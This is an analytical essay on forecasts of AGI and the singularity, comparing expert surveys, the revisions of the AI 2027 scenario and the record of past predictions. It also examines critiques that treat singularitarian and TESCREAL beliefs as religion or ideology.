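Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a much bigger survey from October 2023. They heard from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of 15%. The combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. Researchers then gave the chances of two further developments once machines had cleared it:

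| What follows | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology advances dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

A third question was about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

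The typical researcher therefore considered an intelligence explosion a serious possibility but did not predict one. Researchers also thought fast technological progress was more likely than vastly superhuman AI, which makes sense if a singularity doesn't require superintelligence. The exact gap between the two estimates means little, though, because "dramatically" and "vastly" are vague.

### All tasks or all occupations

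Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The date for even odds was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task.

This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or close to it. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the answers is badly wrong.

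Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Earlier questions may have influenced the occupations group, who had already estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they may have found it harder to imagine machines doing every job. The tasks question also told people to assume no major disruption to science, but it is hard to see how that could explain a gap of seven decades.

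A subtler change of wording also affected the answers. Some people estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50%, while others estimated the probability for a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. To get the published date of 2047, which combines both groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

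The 2047 date is not reliable enough to plan around as if it were a measurement. Changes between surveys with the same wording are better evidence, because a bias in the wording should affect both surveys. Between summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. In the previous six years, the date for all tasks had moved by one year.

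### How the dates have moved

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest large set of expert dates for AGI, from an April and May survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The paper defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as they do.

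| Forecast | What machines must do | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at expert level | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 24 |
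| Metaculus, early 2026 | A narrower set of tests | 2033 | 7 |

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about 25 years away, and Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions tend to cluster there. Three of the six rows fit that pattern. The Metaculus forecasts don't. Their median was about 2070 in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues, and it has moved 37 years earlier in the six years since. Sarma and colleagues think that such sites are probably biased towards early dates, because they need tests that someone can check, and those are usually easier to satisfy than a broad concept of AGI.

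The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving. The median expert put the chance of that happening before 2100 at 80%, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, and their corresponding date was 2047.

The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second is a median, but many of these experts seem to think AI could change the world as much as farming did without meeting their definition of AGI.

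All this was before the autumn's mathematical results. One of the panel's forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. The experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's test by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

### Three archetypes

Averages like these hide very different views of how technology develops. In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues sort experts into three archetypes.

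| Archetype | Main expectation | Dates | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods with more computing power, and help from AI in research, will be enough | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner, Amodei |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Deep learning is a sound basis, but AGI needs new ideas as well | AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, or the 2050s and later if the ideas have to be radical | LeCun, Marcus |
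| Economic skeptics | Whatever AI can do, the economy will be slow to use it | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Economic skeptics answer a different question from the other two groups, so someone could be both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. Sarma and colleagues accept that people can hold a mix of these positions.

The first archetype does not quite fit its own examples. Sarma and colleagues write that scaling maximalists consider better algorithms incidental compared with more computing power. But *AI 2027* depends on AI taking over AI research, and much of that research would produce better algorithms. The first two groups may therefore disagree less about whether AGI needs new ideas than about whether AI can come up with them.

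### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* has publicly revised its dates several times, which few forecasts do. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario's dates were modes (the single most likely dates), not medians. If AI could be delayed by decades but can't arrive much sooner than 2027, then 2027 can be the most likely year even though AI will probably arrive later.

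By the end of 2025 the authors' medians were well past 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, was late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved that median to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also started using a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, since nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

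The biggest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They count this milestone as reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually everything.

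Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the original scenario. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, the model may well be wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss what their mistake might have been but reach no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts still uses the old model, discarding every run that doesn't match METR's figure, and gives a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. And METR wouldn't have been surprised if the overall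 speed-up were only 1.3. AI's contribution would then be about 1.2 instead of 1.7, which would remove much of the reason for the revision.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more basic objection. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and has no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is better than experts at everything. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt that step, because it may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. The objection seems right, so someone could accept the 2027 date for the researcher and still expect superintelligence much later.

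Other people revised their forecasts in the same weeks. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz describes the revisions he covers as responses to the METR report, so those revisions rest largely on the same evidence.

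### The record so far

The table compares some well-known predictions with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Prediction | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams: accelerating thought reaches its limit by 2025 | 1909 | Missed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | 1999 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | 2005 | Open |
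| Geoffrey Hinton: AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | 2016 | Missed |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Missed |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054 (median) | 2024 | Overtaken in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei: AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | 2025 | Open |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman programmers, then superintelligence, during 2027 | 2025 | Open |

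Fisher and Severini give Adams's date and quote his expectation of "a straight line to infinity". He preferred an alternative date, 1921, but both dates were wrong. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it wouldn't arrive before 2005, though hardly anyone would have disagreed.

Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 has held up better than most. It was 11 years earlier than the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but is now only four years earlier than the Metaculus forecast. It may still be wrong, but it is harder to dismiss as absurd than it once was.

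The least accurate forecast in the table was too sceptical about AI. The Millennium problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. Todd, who describes the survey, had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

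Experts also misjudged which abilities would come first. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. They may have gone by what is hard for people, but whether a computer can check the answer seems to matter more for AI.

Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the general public most of all. For example, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But overall, events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it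 one of the more accurate forecasts.

Company leaders, by contrast, were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one correct prediction among the five prominent ones it had settled by September, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the misses was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, a level that Anthropic itself reported for September 2026. Five predictions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average.

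Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right for tests related to AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters were about right on test scores for 2025 but too low on revenue. These forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030. Predicting the next year's test scores well counts in their favour, but it remains uncertain how progress on tests will translate into human-level AI.

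Skeptics about AI's economic impact have also predicted well. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The recent record is therefore much stronger evidence against the view that AI would gain abilities slowly than against the view that the economy will be slow to use them.

### Grading a loose prediction

Most of the open predictions in the table may never get a clear verdict. Lee (2026) discusses one example, the prediction "AGI 2027", in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"). It is the last of nine predictions in this year's *State of AI Report*, and the only one without a definition. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the report annually with predictions for the next 12 months, and grades them a year later. He graded two of the predictions in last year's edition as right, five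 as partly right and three as wrong.

A prediction like that clearly fails if the year passes and nobody thinks AGI has arrived, but success is harder to confirm because people define AGI differently. In September 2026 Huang and Brockman were already saying that AGI was here, so somebody will certainly be able to say so at the end of 2027. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 has the same problem. The same AI could show that his date was too late by a generous definition and decades too early by a strict one.

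The Forecasting Research Institute's solution is to ask whether more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This question will have a definite answer, but experts have to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology. Forecasts of this kind are also easy to misreport. On another question, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. The institute's 2025 report originally presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and a reader's note in the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes the correction.

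A better solution is to define the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by what people would do in response, since no company will fire all its researchers to test for one. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI companies should have little use for human researchers by the end of 2027, and outsiders should be able to tell by whether the companies are still hiring them.

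## Are these beliefs a religion or an ideology?

Someone who gives even odds of human-level AI by 2047 has only made a forecast. In a belief system, people link many claims to one another and to values, such as the wish to abolish death, and a community maintains the whole set. Singularitarianism was a belief system in this sense, with written principles and a name for its members.

### Friends of the singularity

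Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Plus was an Extropian, one of a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the word to people who thought it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and worked towards it. He graded their effort, counting helping when a chance came up as 25%, looking for chances as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%.

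Two further principles limited the kind of singularity members could work toward. It had to be a natural event that people brought about with technology, and it had to be for everyone, so anyone who wanted to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. Yudkowsky denied that the principles were "articles of faith" and said that nobody, himself included, had authority over other singularitarians.

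Like other small communities, the movement soon had an FAQ and a mailing list. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* answered common questions for readers who already knew transhumanist ideas. The mailing list screened its members. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gave strangers several options, one of which was to give a reason "why I should be begging you to join".

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create superintelligence as fast as possible, and he opposed suppressing any technology. He soon began to worry that great intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence. He has expected superintelligence throughout, but he now wants AI development to stop.

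Few people now call themselves singularitarians. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One exception is in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose author still has "singularitarian" on a business card. The stance consists of six claims: AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would fundamentally change human existence, would be very hard to control, might turn out terribly and might turn out wonderfully. Accepting these claims wouldn't make someone a singularitarian by Yudkowsky's definition, because a person could accept all six without wanting AGI or doing anything to bring it about.

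The ideas spread more widely than the name. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the computing power of machines and brains and predicted human-level AI in the 2020s. Vinge cited the estimate, and Kurzweil popularised the method, which influenced Shane Legg before he co-founded DeepMind. Fisher and Severini find the same influence in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder. Suleyman distances himself from singularitarians but still treats exponential growth as inherent in technology.

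They also think Bostrom let singularitarian ideas in indirectly. His *Superintelligence* rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relies on surveys of experts instead, but about 68% of the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from conferences organised by the people running it. This is a good reason to distrust that survey but a weaker one to distrust expert forecasts in general, because Grace and colleagues asked a far wider group and, on one of their two questions, still got even odds of human-level AI within a few decades.

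### Salvation by machine

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci calls the religious pattern "Apocalyptic AI". Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers described a corrupt world that God would soon replace with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new, purified bodies. Geraci found the same sequence in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, where technology takes God's place and people with failing bodies and slow brains are suddenly transformed into immortal minds in machines. Ali (2019) relates such apocalyptic themes to race, using the term "algorithmic racism".

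Much of the evidence for calling these beliefs religious comes from believers themselves. Asked in a documentary whether God exists, Kurzweil answered, "Not yet." In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel expects future technology to achieve "by scientific means, most of the promises of religions". One of Yudkowsky's principles, titled "Apotheosis" (elevation to godhood), offered the possibility of "life without bound, without end".

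In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres draws further parallels with religion. In this comparison, AGI is God, or a demon if it turns on its makers, and companies like Alcor offer resurrection by freezing customers' bodies in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Torres thinks twentieth-century atheists invented this secular religion because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that older religions had provided.

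The comparison is strongest as an explanation of why people believe. If a forecast offers eternal life and a part in the most important event in history, people have a motive to accept it on poor evidence and to postpone the date when it fails. The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in 2008. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer gives Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as examples of smart people with preposterous beliefs.

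But a belief can resemble religion and still be true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from something like a single atom. Some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis, but observations eventually settled the matter in favour of the Big Bang. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

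The pattern also fits too many views. It includes both heaven and hell, so it covers Andreessen as well as Yudkowsky and excludes only people who expect nothing much to happen. Warnings about climate change also have a guilty present, a coming disaster and a call to change our ways, but they should be judged only on the facts about the climate. The pattern even fits Torres, whom Brennan quotes as saying that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

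A fair-minded believer might still grant that comparing these beliefs to a religion or an ideology is useful, because it helps people decide whose word to take. Someone who hopes AI will save him from dying is a poor judge of when it will arrive, much as a company is a poor judge of its own products. But nobody's hopes affect the length of the tasks that AI can complete, or whether a proof checks in Lean.

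The comparison therefore applies best to Kurzweil's singularity, which nobody has been able to measure and in which people merge with machines and intelligence spreads through the universe. It applies to superintelligence when people imagine something all-knowing, though neither Bostrom's definition nor DeepMind's requires that. It hardly applies to AGI, because a machine that matched the median office worker would be remarkable but wouldn't offer anyone salvation.

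### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a more political charge. They argue that companies are trying to build AGI because of a family of overlapping ideologies, which they named TESCREAL after the ideologies' initials.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, committed to perpetual progress |
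| Singularitarianism | Greater-than-human intelligence is coming, and people should help to bring it about |
| Cosmism | People will merge with technology and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better (the community around LessWrong) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously |

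Their case starts with the people and money involved. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Goertzel all took part in the Extropian movement. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two organisations that study threats to humanity's survival. For a while, Andreessen described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks that is only part of the explanation.

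Critics also link the movement's values to eugenics. Truthdig points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and that Bostrom listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It also says that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers evade accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the humanity these utopias would liberate does not include Black and other marginalised people.

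Longtermism can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. An action that raised the chance of that future by one part in a trillion trillion would be worth 10³⁴ lives on average, far more than the eight billion now on Earth. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces companies' claims that developing AGI is a moral duty to this kind of ethics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a blunter criticism that elites worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them as soon as it reached everybody else.

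Brennan agrees that the people on the list share premises they often fail to notice. Republicans and Democrats would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. Similarly, Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect the future to get very strange very quickly. But sharing premises doesn't mean people share one creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and philosophers in these circles mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve.

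Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This seems mostly right. A 1% risk of extinction comes to more than 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is serious even without counting the 10⁵⁸ digital people who might exist in the future. Whether to count them would matter more if the risk were one in a billion.

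Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history of ideas. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contend that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but can't properly test an undefined system like "AGI" for safety. Precise definitions such as Hendrycks and colleagues' answer only part of this objection, because people would put a general system to more uses than anyone could test in advance, and a superintelligence would be even harder to test.

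That is a serious reason not to build AGI, but it doesn't make AGI less likely to be possible. The same goes for the rest of the TESCREAL critique, including its overlap with Hanna and Bender's complaint that talk of AGI suits the companies. The critique bears on why people want AGI and superintelligence, who would benefit and who should decide, but much less on whether the forecasts are accurate, since an accurate forecast can still serve somebody's interests.

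### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini criticize both sides. They call people who expect AGI to arrive soon and change society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think this is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak "skeptics", such as Modis, also forecast the distant future but expect a different curve. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that such forecasts are worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu comes close to this view, having limited his estimates of AI's effects to the next ten years.

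Everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

| Question | Typical transformationalist answer | Typical skeptical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it? | Yes, and machines have the advantage of speed | Perhaps not, since real intelligence may depend on biology |
| What time frame should a forecast use? | All of human history, or even the time since the Big Bang | A few years, or a decade at most |
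| What course does technology take? | Innovations outpace the bottlenecks, so growth accelerates | Bottlenecks keep up with innovations or overtake them |

Fisher and Severini say that science can't prove any of the answers. A transformationalist needs all three to be right, which makes the position hard to argue for. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure that all three are right. A strong transformationalist has to be certain of all three, and Fisher and Severini think this requires something closer to faith in technology than to science.

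This criticism of Kurzweil is fair, but it is less fair to someone who believes only in AGI, because there is more evidence on some of the three questions than on others, and AGI doesn't depend on all of them.

Philosophers such as John Searle, who doubt that machines can be intelligent, are mainly concerned with understanding and consciousness. Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence concern performance. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced is correct whether or not Claude understood it. Consciousness matters far more to people who hope to live on as software, because an uploaded copy would be of no use to them if machines can't be conscious.

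Forecasts of AGI can also rely on measurements of AI's abilities, which cover less than a decade, rather than on history going back to the Big Bang. People can check the short-range forecasts based on these measurements. But accuracy over one year doesn't guarantee accuracy over twenty, so the second question remains open for the singularity in 2045.

The third question looks technical. Fisher and Severini call the result a singularity if innovations outpace bottlenecks, a steady state if the two stay level, and stagnation if innovations fall behind. Economists make nearly the same distinction with a ratio for research, λ/β, depending on whether it is above, at or below 1. The estimates are poor, but data could in principle answer the question.

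Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar reliance on hidden assumptions when they examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support, borrowed models of accelerating growth or described AI as if it were a person. These are weaknesses in the academic literature, but the reviewers ran their search in September 2024, before METR published its time horizons, and left out the blogs and institute reports where much of the debate takes place.

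Skeptics also make assumptions. An S-curve suits the percentage of people who use the internet, because it can't exceed 100, but the history of technology has no such maximum. Even for the internet, Modis set the ceiling too low. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI that learns from people won't outperform them where there is no good information about the desired outcome. In mathematics, a proof checker provides that information, and AI has surpassed the best people. His claim may still hold for management or design, but it needs to be tested there.

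A government that refuses to forecast AI more than ten years ahead still has to plan pensions and power stations, and in practice it will plan for a world without AGI.

Some critics of the technology industry are as fatalistic as the believers. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen and DAIR. They say some critical scholars treat AI's harms as so deeply rooted that regulation is futile, which leaves as little room for choice as the singularity does. DAIR's text is a poor example of this fatalism, however, since DAIR writes that communities can reshape or refuse harmful systems.

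### Can belief make itself true?

Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligence were so great that people would do anything to get it first. Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

The best precedent is Moore's law. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about chips, but the semiconductor industry then based its plans on the trend, so suppliers and chip makers could all prepare for the same date. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

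Good evidence also shows that belief in AGI attracts money. Safe Superintelligence had no product, so its investors can only have been paying for its founder and its prospects. Rivalry is harder to measure, but it appears in official documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study of AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once they had invested on that basis, they needed returns, which committed them further. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse has also spurred believers to build AGI first.

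None of this shows how much sooner AGI will arrive because people believe in it. Some of the crucial work had more ordinary motives. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Spending is probably the input most sensitive to belief, and by Genewein and colleagues' figures it accounts for about 1.3 of the 3.5 doublings in effective compute each year. Better chips and algorithms account for the rest, though developing them also takes money.

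People who fund AI because they expect rapid progress can't control how much progress their money buys. The chip industry kept to Moore's law for decades, but only by employing many more researchers. Confident funders might bring AGI, and perhaps superintelligence, forward by paying for more chips and experiments. They have much less influence over whether progress then accelerates into a singularity, because that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

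If enough people believed the most alarming forecasts, their belief might also prevent those forecasts from coming true. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts may provoke regulation that changes the course of events, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model because of what its leaders expect AI to become.

Critics who say that belief will bring about AGI also concede that AGI is possible, because money and rivalry can only speed up the invention of something possible.
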